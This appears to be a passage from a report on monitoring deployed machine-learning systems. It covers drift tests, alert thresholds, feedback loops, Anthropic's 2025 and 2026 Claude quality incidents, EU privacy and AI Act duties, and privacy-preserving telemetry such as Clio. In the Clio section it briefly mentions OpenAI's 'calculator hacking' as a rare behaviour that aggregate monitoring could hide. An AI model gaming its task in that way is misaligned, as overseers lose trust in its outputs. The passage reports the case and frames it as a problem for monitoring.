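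Teams need different monitors for drift in the inputs, usually called feature drift, and drift in how inputs relate to outcomes, usually called concept drift.

In the earlier subgroup example, B caught 78% of online frauds and 65% of cash-machine frauds. If online payments rose from 40% to 60% of traffic before Christmas, and each kind of payment stayed as risky as before, online frauds would rise from 1,600 to 2,400 a day and cash-machine frauds would fall from 400 to about 267. B's recall would only go from 75% to 76% despite the large change in inputs, but the bank would still lose more money because there would be more fraud.

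If thieves discover that B rarely blocks small supermarket payments, they might switch 500 frauds a day, all of which B would have caught, to payments of that kind. B's recall would then fall from 75% to 50%. If the bank normally sees 200,000 supermarket payments a day, an extra 500 is well within ordinary variation. The inputs would look the same as before, but a small supermarket payment would be more likely to be fraudulent.

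The number of blocked payments would be more useful in this case, because it would fall from 3,000 to 2,500 a day and trigger the alert in the table. But the bank couldn't tell from the drop alone whether B had got worse or there was less fraud. If thieves made the switch gradually over 12 weeks, the count would never fall more than about 190 below the rolling baseline, and the bank would get no alert.

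Feature drift is among the properties teams monitor most often, but only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed describe monitoring concept drift. This is likely because directly measuring a change in outcomes requires labels.

### Before the labels arrive

#### Data checks

Data checks are rules that valid inputs should satisfy. The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues checked that values fell within set bounds, that columns had the expected types and that not too many values were missing. One engineer gave the example of a table that should have covered 50 states but covered only 40.

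These checks miss values that are plausible but incorrect. If a supplier starts sending amounts in euros instead of dollars, every value still falls within its bounds. A table that nobody has refreshed for months also passes, unless the team checks its age. The checks also need to cover each part of a complex input. One engineer found that half of the fields inside a single input had been empty for a long time.

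#### Drift tests

A drift test compares the distribution of recent inputs or scores with the baseline. A team can use the chi-squared test for categories, such as online and cash-machine payments, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values, such as payment amounts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

With a million payments in each period, such tests detect very small changes. A rise in online payments from 40% to 41% is about 14 standard errors. Teams therefore often measure the size of the change as well. One common measure is the population stability index:

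PSI = the sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) over all categories

The rise from 40% to 41% gives a PSI of about 0.0004. By a common convention, values below 0.1 are small and values above 0.25 are large.

A drift test can show where to look for a problem, but not whether the model is still accurate, because harmful changes do not always alter the inputs and large changes in the inputs are not always harmful. The Christmas example has a PSI of 0.16 and almost no effect on recall, while the supermarket fraud has a PSI below 0.00001 and reduces recall by 25 points.

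Most existing methods for detecting drift are designed for tables of numbers and categories. Naveed and colleagues list drift in the meaning of text and in language-model outputs as an open problem. A team running a chatbot can at least track the languages, topics and lengths of its conversations.

#### Accuracy estimated from confidence

If a model's scores are well calibrated, they can stand in for the missing labels. Calibrated means that among payments with a score of 30%, about 30% are fraudulent. The bank can then estimate:

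precision = the sum of the scores of blocked payments ÷ the number of blocked payments

recall = the sum of the scores of blocked payments ÷ the sum of all scores

If B's 3,000 blocked payments have an average score of 50%, they should include about 1,500 frauds. The other 997,000 payments might have an average score of 0.05%, which adds up to about 500 missed frauds. This gives same-day estimates of 50% for precision and 75% for recall.

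The method assumes that the scores remain calibrated. This can hold when only the mix of inputs changes, if the scores were accurate for each kind of payment. It fails when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, because the scores are based on the old relationship. After the switch to supermarkets, B blocks 2,500 payments. If their average score is still 50% and the scores of the other payments still add up to 500, the estimated recall is 1,250 ÷ 1,750, or 71%, while the true recall is 50%.

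The recall estimate is also sensitive to tiny errors in low scores. If the average score for unblocked payments were 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the estimated number of missed frauds would double and estimated recall would fall to 60%. A model trained on all the frauds but only a sample of the honest payments produces scores that are far too high until the team corrects them.

#### Small samples labelled every day

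The bank can also pay investigators to check 20 randomly chosen blocked payments a day. This works even if the inputs, the scores or the meaning of either changes, as long as the sample is random and the investigators are usually right.

The main weakness is the small sample. One day's estimate of precision has a standard error of 11 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, the bank needs about 200 checks, which take ten days, still much less than 60. Daily checks can't detect a fall in recall this quickly, because so few unblocked payments are fraudulent.

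Naveed and colleagues suggest prioritizing checks of uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases where monitors disagree. This finds more errors per check, but the team must weight the results before estimating overall accuracy. They also recommend checking some cases that no monitor flagged. In the supermarket example, investigators who checked only payments scoring just below the threshold would miss the new frauds, which have low scores.

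When the labels arrive, the team can compare them with the earlier estimates. Over several months, these comparisons show which indirect measures are worth watching. Teams that use a language model as a daily judge should also recheck its grades against human grades as the judge, the product and the users change.

### The arithmetic of alerts

The bank blocks 0.3% of 1,000,000 payments a day. If payments were independent, the standard error of that rate would be:

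SE = √(0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.000055

The standard error is about 0.0055 percentage points, or 55 payments. A day with 3,150 blocks instead of 3,000 would be 2.7 standard errors above the baseline, which is significant at the 1% level. But the formula accounts only for chance variation among payments. It leaves out ordinary differences between one Friday and the next, such as a payday or a sale at a large shop, which could cause a 5% rise.

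A better limit is based on the variation in the bank's own records. If the counts for the same weekday have a standard deviation of 150, a limit of three standard deviations is 450 payments, the figure in the table of monitors. If the counts are normally distributed, this limit would give about one false alarm a year. Holidays will add more unless the bank handles them separately.

A single monitor with one false alarm a year is no burden, but the number of monitors grows quickly. Tracking twenty measures in each of ten regions takes 200 checks. If each check runs daily at the 1% level, they produce an average of two false alarms a day even if nothing is wrong, or 28 in a two-week shift. If a real fault occurs once a month and the monitors always detect it, there will be about 60 false alarms for each real one.

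Practitioners' reports are similar. An engineer at a small company told Shankar and colleagues that people were "getting bombed with these alerts". One at a large company estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one, years earlier, that was worth getting up for at night. Too many false alarms led people to silence alerts, which could hide a real loss of accuracy. New engineers on another team were so overwhelmed in their first two shifts that they accompanied a colleague until they knew the usual patterns.

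Setting better alert thresholds is hard. An engineer at a large company said that nobody knew what thresholds to choose, and that the alerting software was not the problem. Naveed and colleagues found difficulties with alert quality and thresholds in 15 of the sources they reviewed.

The bank has several ways to reduce false alarms:

- **Use a stricter limit.** To get one false alarm a month from 200 daily checks, each check needs a limit of about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 2.6. Smaller faults will then go unnoticed for longer.
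- **Wait for a second day.** If an alert requires two bad days in a row and the days are independent, 200 checks give one false alarm about every 50 days. This costs a day's delay, so it doesn't suit outages.
- **Combine related alerts.** When a data feed fails in all ten regions, the engineer needs one message, not ten.
- **Reserve urgent alerts for urgent problems.** A slow change in customers' ages can go in a weekly report.

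One company was building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on the same type before. This could save a lot of time, but it would tend to hide the first real alert of a rare type that had always been false before. Experienced engineers in the study generally preferred to filter the alerts themselves.

### From an alert to a response

An alert rarely shows what caused the problem. The review by Naveed and colleagues found that tracing a problem to its cause among connected parts was the most common difficulty, appearing in 31 sources. Few existing tools help with this. A useful first step is to list everything that changed shortly before the alert, including releases, settings and data suppliers.

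Teams may need to protect customers from a model's errors before anyone knows the cause. Five of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model ready as a backup, and others added rules in ordinary code. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. The team added a rule to match similar spellings because correcting the training data would have taken much longer.

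Such rules accumulate. At one company, engineers thought removing old rules was too risky, even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might have come to depend on them. Rules would be easier to remove if engineers recorded the reason for each one and a date to review it.

Retraining is a common automatic response to drift, but it can make a data fault worse. If the country feed breaks and the bank retrains B on the damaged data, the new model will learn to ignore the country and will keep ignoring it after someone repairs the feed. Naveed and colleagues recommend that a new automatic response begin as a suggestion to the engineer, then run only with approval, and become fully automatic once it has proved reliable.

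### When a model's warnings change the outcome

A model that prevents the outcome it predicts can appear to get worse. Suppose that a hospital model flags 200 patients a month as likely to deteriorate. The table shows what happens if nobody acts on the warnings, and if staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the expected cases:

| | Nobody acts | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
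| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 120 | 80 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent recall | 67% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns. If staff prevented every case they were warned about, its precision and recall would both fall to zero.

When a model flags patients who are likely to deteriorate and staff treat them early, fewer of them deteriorate, so the model's predictions look wrong. An ordinary accuracy monitor would therefore raise an alarm when the model is doing the most good. Retraining could then cause harm, because the new data would show that patients like those flagged usually do well. The retrained model might stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and more of them would deteriorate.

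The total number of patients who deteriorate is a better measure, though it can change for other reasons. The hospital should also record who received treatment because of a warning, and keep the results of any silent trial as a baseline. Withholding a random share of warnings would give clearer evidence but would usually be unethical. A bank has more freedom to experiment, and the 1% of flagged payments that it lets through at random give it outcomes that its own blocks haven't changed. Naveed and colleagues list accounting for the effects of interventions, such as these treatments and blocks, as one of the open problems in monitoring.

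Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose two shops have the same fraud rate, but B gives one of them higher scores, so investigators check 80 payments there and 20 at the other. If 10% of the payments checked at each shop are fraudulent, they find eight frauds at the first shop and two at the second. A new model that uses the number of confirmed frauds as an input will treat the first shop as four times as risky, and the bank will send even more investigators there. The bank can break this loop by choosing some checks at random.

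### Checking that the monitors work

A monitor, like a model, can fail without anyone noticing. If the program that counts blocked payments stops, its dashboard may keep showing yesterday's normal figure. The bank should send an alert when a measure stops arriving, and test the other monitors with deliberate faults. For example, it could remove the country from a copy of the live data and check whether the right person receives an alert, how long that takes and whether they can find the cause. It could also replay last year's records to count how many known faults the current limits would have caught and how many false alarms they would have produced.

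A team can't assume that a tool's supplier has already done this. Of the 94 sources in the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The evidence that they offer is thin:

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources are websites for monitoring tools. Some report high usage, such as 4,000 customer teams or 10 billion monitored predictions, but these figures don't show that a tool detects faults or helps fix them. Even the formal evaluations mostly measure detection accuracy and speed, and few measure the effects on engineers' work or on the business.

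The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes products built on language models. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. The review excluded methods with no sign of real-world use, so it doesn't cover all research on drift. It doesn't show that the untested tools fail, but it gives a team good reason to test a tool on the team's own past faults before relying on it.

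### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault begins to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a coming version that could read longer texts |
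| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips begins to corrupt some output, putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code |
| 25–26 August | Engineers change how the system selects each token (a word or part of a word) and remove an old workaround, which exposes a compiler fault that sometimes discards the most likely token |
| 29 August | A routine change in how the system spreads its load sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints rise |
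| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2–4 September | Engineers correct the setting and the routing, and reverse the token-selection change for one model |
| 12 September | Engineers reverse that change for another model, Opus 3 |

During the month that the routing fault lasted, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of requests can affect many people. If 1% of requests go wrong at random, someone who makes 35 requests has a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. In this case the errors were clustered by user, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

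#### What the evaluations missed

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures did not show the decline. The company said this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). An agent may notice and correct a faulty line of code and still pass the test, but the user has waited longer and may have lost confidence in the agent.

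An average score is also a poor way to detect a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a 500-question benchmark correctly, and the wrong servers reduce this by ten points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 points. Even at 16%, it falls by only 1.6 points, less than the benchmark's standard error of 1.8. Running the same questions on each group of servers separately would make the ten-point difference much easier to see.

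The evaluations also did not run continuously on the production systems. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that users' requests are going elsewhere.

#### Why the diagnosis took so long

Each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes, and the engineers did not immediately suspect the change to load balancing.

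Privacy controls slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce, which made the reports that users chose to send especially valuable. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the faults. The company also acknowledged that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

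#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one, even though the exact method is slightly less efficient.

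Some engineers thought the plan relied too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could check directly that the token-selection code never discards the most likely token. A benchmark would reveal such a bug only if it lowered the score noticeably.

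### A similar problem in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed another round of poor answers to three changes to Claude Code and related products, not to the systems that run the models.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Most users had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, so a monitor that counted keeping the default as approval would have been misleading.

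On 26 March, engineers released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a mistake, it cleared the reasoning again at every later step of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff had not caught the mistake. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the fault hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

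This fault also stopped the system from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Tracking this reuse separately for resumed sessions might have given an earlier warning than any measure of answer quality.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

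As in 2025, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic said that users' specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults. It now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public and to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make answers worse.

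## Legal, contractual and ethical limits on live testing and telemetry

To check whether model B wrongly blocked a payment, the bank needs a record of who paid whom, when and how much. The same record can show that a customer attends a cancer clinic or sends money to a former partner. Chat logs can reveal more, because people enter medical questions, work documents and other people's secrets.

Removing names from records gives limited protection. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. The details that help an engineer trace a fault are often the ones that identify the customer, so most organisations restrict access to them. Nahar and colleagues found that internal privacy and security policies were a common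 obstacle for teams that needed data.

### Purpose and minimisation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. If a bank hires a vendor to score payments, the bank is normally the controller and the vendor the processor. If the vendor also uses those payments to improve a product for other banks, it usually becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

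Two principles in Article 5 matter most for telemetry. Purpose limitation means that an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. Testing a new fraud detector on payments collected to prevent fraud is compatible, but using the same log to predict which customers will divorce is not. Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires, so a possible future use is a weak reason to store a field. Article 5 also limits how long the organisation keeps data in identifiable form. The bank's plan to keep all payments for 90 days and then only a sample is easier to defend than indefinite storage, because the bank can cite the label delay as its reason for keeping them that long.

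The legal basis for using personal data in AI is less settled. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own need against people's rights but doesn't require consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this use has been legally disputed. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a position that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a basis for both developing and operating AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position would also keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). These changes are not law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

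### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act requires some record-keeping, whereas the GDPR mostly limits it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products under Annex I. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both provider and deployer.

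| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system so that it can record events automatically; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, and pass on relevant findings |
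| Serious incident | Report it to the authorities | Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

The European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 72* pages and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describe the provider's duties. The Commission's *Article 26* page describes the deployer's duties, including that a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

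#### What applies now

The logging duties and all of the deployer's duties in the table do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The provider's monitoring duty is in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the monitoring duty probably has no practical effect until those rules apply.

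A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A team that replaces model A with model B after the relevant date will have to decide whether the replacement is a significant design change.

The details of how to comply are also missing. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish a template for the monitoring plan. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

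The payment detector would probably not be high-risk even after 2027. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that a system is not classified as high-risk if its main intended purpose is detecting fraud. A bank that used the same scores mainly to decide who gets a loan couldn't rely on that exception. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, a bank can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

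#### Six months of logs and the GDPR

The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR, according to the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. An organisation therefore has to keep logs long enough to satisfy the AI Act without keeping personal data longer than the GDPR allows. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This minimum applies to events the system records automatically, which need not include every customer's name or the full text of every conversation.

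Six months would be ample for the bank's 60-day recall measure but far too short for a model that approves five-year loans, because most defaults come later. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the lender can argue for keeping records longer, but it still needs a reason for each kind of data.

Teams need data on ethnicity or health to check whether a model treats groups differently, but the GDPR strictly limits the use of such data. The July amendment already helps with this testing by extending an exception for detecting and correcting bias to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The exception applies only when the data is strictly necessary, and the team must follow safeguards such as tight access controls, so a team can't use it to collect everyone's ethnicity for a general dashboard.

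### Monitoring medical AI in the United States

US law relies more on reports of harm. A manufacturer must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

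These duties work poorly for silent failures. If a model gives a low risk score to a patient who later dies of sepsis, doctors may blame the disease and never suspect the software. A fall in recall from 75% to 65% could harm many patients without any single case looking like a malfunction.

The FDA has tried to fill part of this gap with guidance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 also encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance after release. Guidance is not binding, so in practice hospitals do much of the accuracy checking, as they did with the Epic sepsis model.

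A hospital can generally use patient records to assess its own quality of care without asking each patient. A vendor that handles those records for the hospital may use them only as its contract and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allow. A vendor that manufactures a model may therefore be responsible for it even though only the vendor's customers can see the live results.

### What customers' contracts rule out

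Business customers often impose stricter limits than the law does. A vendor that promises not to train on a customer's data can still store it, and a promise to delete data after 30 days may still allow staff to read it before then. Some customers forbid the vendor to retain any content, and this restriction affects testing the most.

Even then, the vendor can take measurements while it processes a request and store only those. They might include response time, errors, the length of the answer, the model version and whether the user asked for another attempt. But the vendor can't replay a failed conversation with a new model or add it to a test set.

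Leaving out customers who forbid review can also bias the results. Suppose a transcription company gets 60% of its traffic from customers who let it review transcripts and 40% from hospitals that don't. Its software gets 4% of words wrong for the first group and 9% for the hospitals. The company's reviewers will report an error rate of 4%, while the true overall rate is 6%. Weighting can't correct this, because the company has no reviewed hospital transcripts to weight. The company could give the hospitals a scoring program to run on their own machines and ask them to send back only the totals.

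#### Three providers' terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all separate business from consumer use. Their published terms in late 2025 were broadly as follows:

| Provider | Business use through an API (a connection for other software) | Consumer chat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training by default; logs kept for up to 30 days to detect abuse; no retention for approved customers | May train on chats unless the user turns this off |
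| Anthropic | No training by default; deletion normally within 30 days; no retention by agreement | User chooses; five years' retention if training is allowed, 30 days if not |
| Google (Gemini) | Paid use: no use of content to improve products, with limited logging for abuse. Free use: Google may use the content, and people may read it | May use chats, and people may read some, unless the user turns this off; reviewed chats kept for up to three years |

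These terms have exceptions, particularly for conversations that a provider flags as abusive, and companies revise them, so a customer needs to check the version in its own contract. The free tier's terms are the easiest to overlook, and a developer who tests a prompt there with real customer records may give Google rights that those customers never agreed to.

Under these terms, providers can study consumer chats in far more detail than business use, so a fault that mainly affects business tasks such as handling insurance claims may take longer to find.

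A provider can't always keep a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order didn't cover API customers with a no-retention agreement, because there was nothing to preserve. In the EU, the July 2026 amendment similarly lets the Commission's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check compliance. If a customer's data is very sensitive, it is safer for the provider not to store it than to promise to delete it later.

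### Measuring without keeping everything

Storing only totals can still expose individuals, because readers can subtract one total from another. If 12 customers of a branch complained last week according to one report, and 11 according to a corrected report that excludes one named customer, readers know that this customer complained. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large enough.

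#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. A method satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

For a simple count in which each person counts once, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1 ÷ ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. This hardly matters if the bank counts 300 complaints in a day, but it makes a count of four complaints about one shop almost useless. Privacy losses add up across reports, so if the same customer can appear in the count every day, 30 daily reports have a combined ε of 15, a very weak guarantee.

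The bank still holds the original records in this arrangement. A stronger version adds the noise on each user's device, so the company never receives a reliable answer about anyone. Suppose a phone app wants to know what share of users saw a harmful answer. Each phone reports the truth half the time and otherwise reports "yes" or "no" at random. A user who saw one reports "yes" with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. If a share q report "yes":

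estimated share = (q − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25)

Teams apply the same correction to an unreliable model judge. With 10,000 users and a true share of 2%, the noise raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.88 percentage points, so the company would need about 39 times as many users to get the same precision.

#### Devices, panels and classifiers

A device can also measure something exactly and send only the result, such as the number of words a user corrected in a transcript, while the recording stays on the device. But if the number rises, engineers can't listen to the recordings to find out why. The measurement also has to be simple enough to run on old devices.

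Members of an opt-in panel let the company read their full conversations, which helps engineers diagnose faults, as user reports did in Anthropic's 2025 incident. But people with the most sensitive questions are probably the least likely to join, so a panel is better for explaining faults than for estimating how common they are.

In automatic classification, a model reads each conversation, stores a label such as "medical" or "dangerous advice", and discards the text. This works well for common categories but badly for rare ones. Suppose 100 in a million conversations contain dangerous advice, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Only 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, and nobody can check them once the text is gone. The team can subtract the expected false alarms, but if it takes the false-alarm rate to be 0.11% instead of 0.10%, its estimate of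 the number of conversations with dangerous advice falls below zero. Keeping flagged conversations briefly for review is therefore worthwhile where the law and the contract allow it.

#### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), combines classification with aggregation. It lets analysts see how people use Claude without reading individual conversations:

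1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A second model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still seem to reveal private information.

This can reveal uses that nobody expected, unlike a fixed list of labels. Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations and found that the most common use was building web and mobile applications, at over 10%. They also tested it on nearly 20,000 invented conversations in several languages, whose topics were already known, and it put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

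The invented conversations were probably tidier than real ones, so the 94% figure may be too high for live use. Clio's protection also depends on models following instructions to leave out private details, and it lacks a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. The minimum group size that protects unusual users also hides unusual faults. OpenAI's "calculator hacking" occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations, so in a run of 100,000, a minimum of 50 conversations per group would hide it completely. Even a lower minimum might not help, because Clio groups conversations by similarity and the 35 could be spread across many topics.

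### Experimenting on people without telling them

Privacy rules don't settle whether a company may test a new model on people who don't know about it. The best-known dispute is over an experiment Facebook ran on the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook removed some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

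The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US rules for federally funded research on people.

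A more recent dispute began in September 2025, when ChatGPT users who had chosen the GPT-4o model noticed that some emotional conversations were going to a different one. OpenAI explained that it was testing a system that moved sensitive messages to models better suited to them, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The company had announced the general plan weeks earlier. Critics objected that it hadn't told people at the moment of the switch, and that some were paying for access to the model they had chosen. OpenAI had a stronger reason than Facebook, because it meant the change to protect people in distress. But a visible label on each switched answer would have taken little effort and met much of the objection.

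#### Is an untested release also an experiment?

Defenders of A/B experiments argue that introducing a change without a comparison is often worse. A bank that gives model B to everyone exposes all its customers to the same uncertainty and learns less. The law scholar Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to an experiment but not to a rollout without one. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often rated an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone.

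Other evidence suggests that people are more consistent than this. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people objected to a corporate experiment about as much as they objected to the worst policy it tested. If so, Facebook's critics disliked hiding friends' good news, and would have disliked it just as much if Facebook had made it a permanent feature.

The main objection to Meyer's argument is that it covers only some experiments. It works when the company could reasonably have released either version to everyone, as with two fraud detectors that both passed their offline tests. It doesn't justify giving people a version the company expects to be worse in order to learn from their reaction. Secrecy seems to me a bigger worry than the comparison itself. When everyone gets a new model, customers and journalists can compare experiences and complain,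 but someone in a hidden 5% group may assume that a problem is their own fault.

 The hidden assignment is harder to defend.

#### When the law requires consent

Under the AI Act, a provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market, outside a supervised official programme, must first obtain their freely given, informed consent (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 61*). The European Commission's *Recital 141* page gives the possible consequences for individuals as the reason. A deployer that takes part, such as a hospital, must sign an agreement with the provider that sets out who is responsible for what (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60*). The consent rule's start date was 2 August 2026, but like the monitoring duty it depends on the definition of high risk, which has been postponed. The rule also concerns systems not yet on the market, so it probably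 doesn't cover an ordinary A/B experiment between two versions already approved for sale.

When a live test requires users' consent, its results may not hold for people who don't take part. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and some will withdraw partway through. The provider can still compare two models fairly by randomising among the users who agreed.

Asking for consent would defeat some tests. If the bank asked customers for permission to let through 1% of suspicious payments, thieves using stolen accounts would agree. The bank can instead describe such tests in its terms, exclude large payments and refund every customer who loses money because of a test. In the earlier example, it would refund the victims of about 98 frauds a week.

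## Who sets the testing and telemetry rules

Privacy law limits how long the bank can keep payment records. Somebody at the bank still has to decide which engineers may read those records, whether the records include the fraud score, and whether to let through 1% of suspicious payments as a test. Many organisations have never assigned such decisions to anyone.

### Decisions that need an owner

The owner of a decision is the person or group that makes it and answers for the result. Other people can advise or do the work. The payment detector needs an owner for at least seven decisions:

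| Decision | Question for the bank | What can happen without an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | How much better than A must B be offline? | The team chooses the mark after seeing the results |
| Live metric | Which measure decides the A/B experiment, and which guardrails apply? | Each team quotes the measure that suits it |
| Contents of the log | Does each record include the score, the threshold and the model version? | Nobody can trace a fault |
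| Access to the log | Who may read individual payments? | The people who could find a fault can't see it, or too many people can read private data |
| Traffic at risk | How many customers get B, and for how long? | A small release grows because nobody objects |
| Stopping a release | Who can return every payment to A? | Engineers wait for permission while B blocks honest customers |
| Alerts | Who investigates at 3 a.m., and who can change the limits? | Everyone assumes that a colleague is looking |

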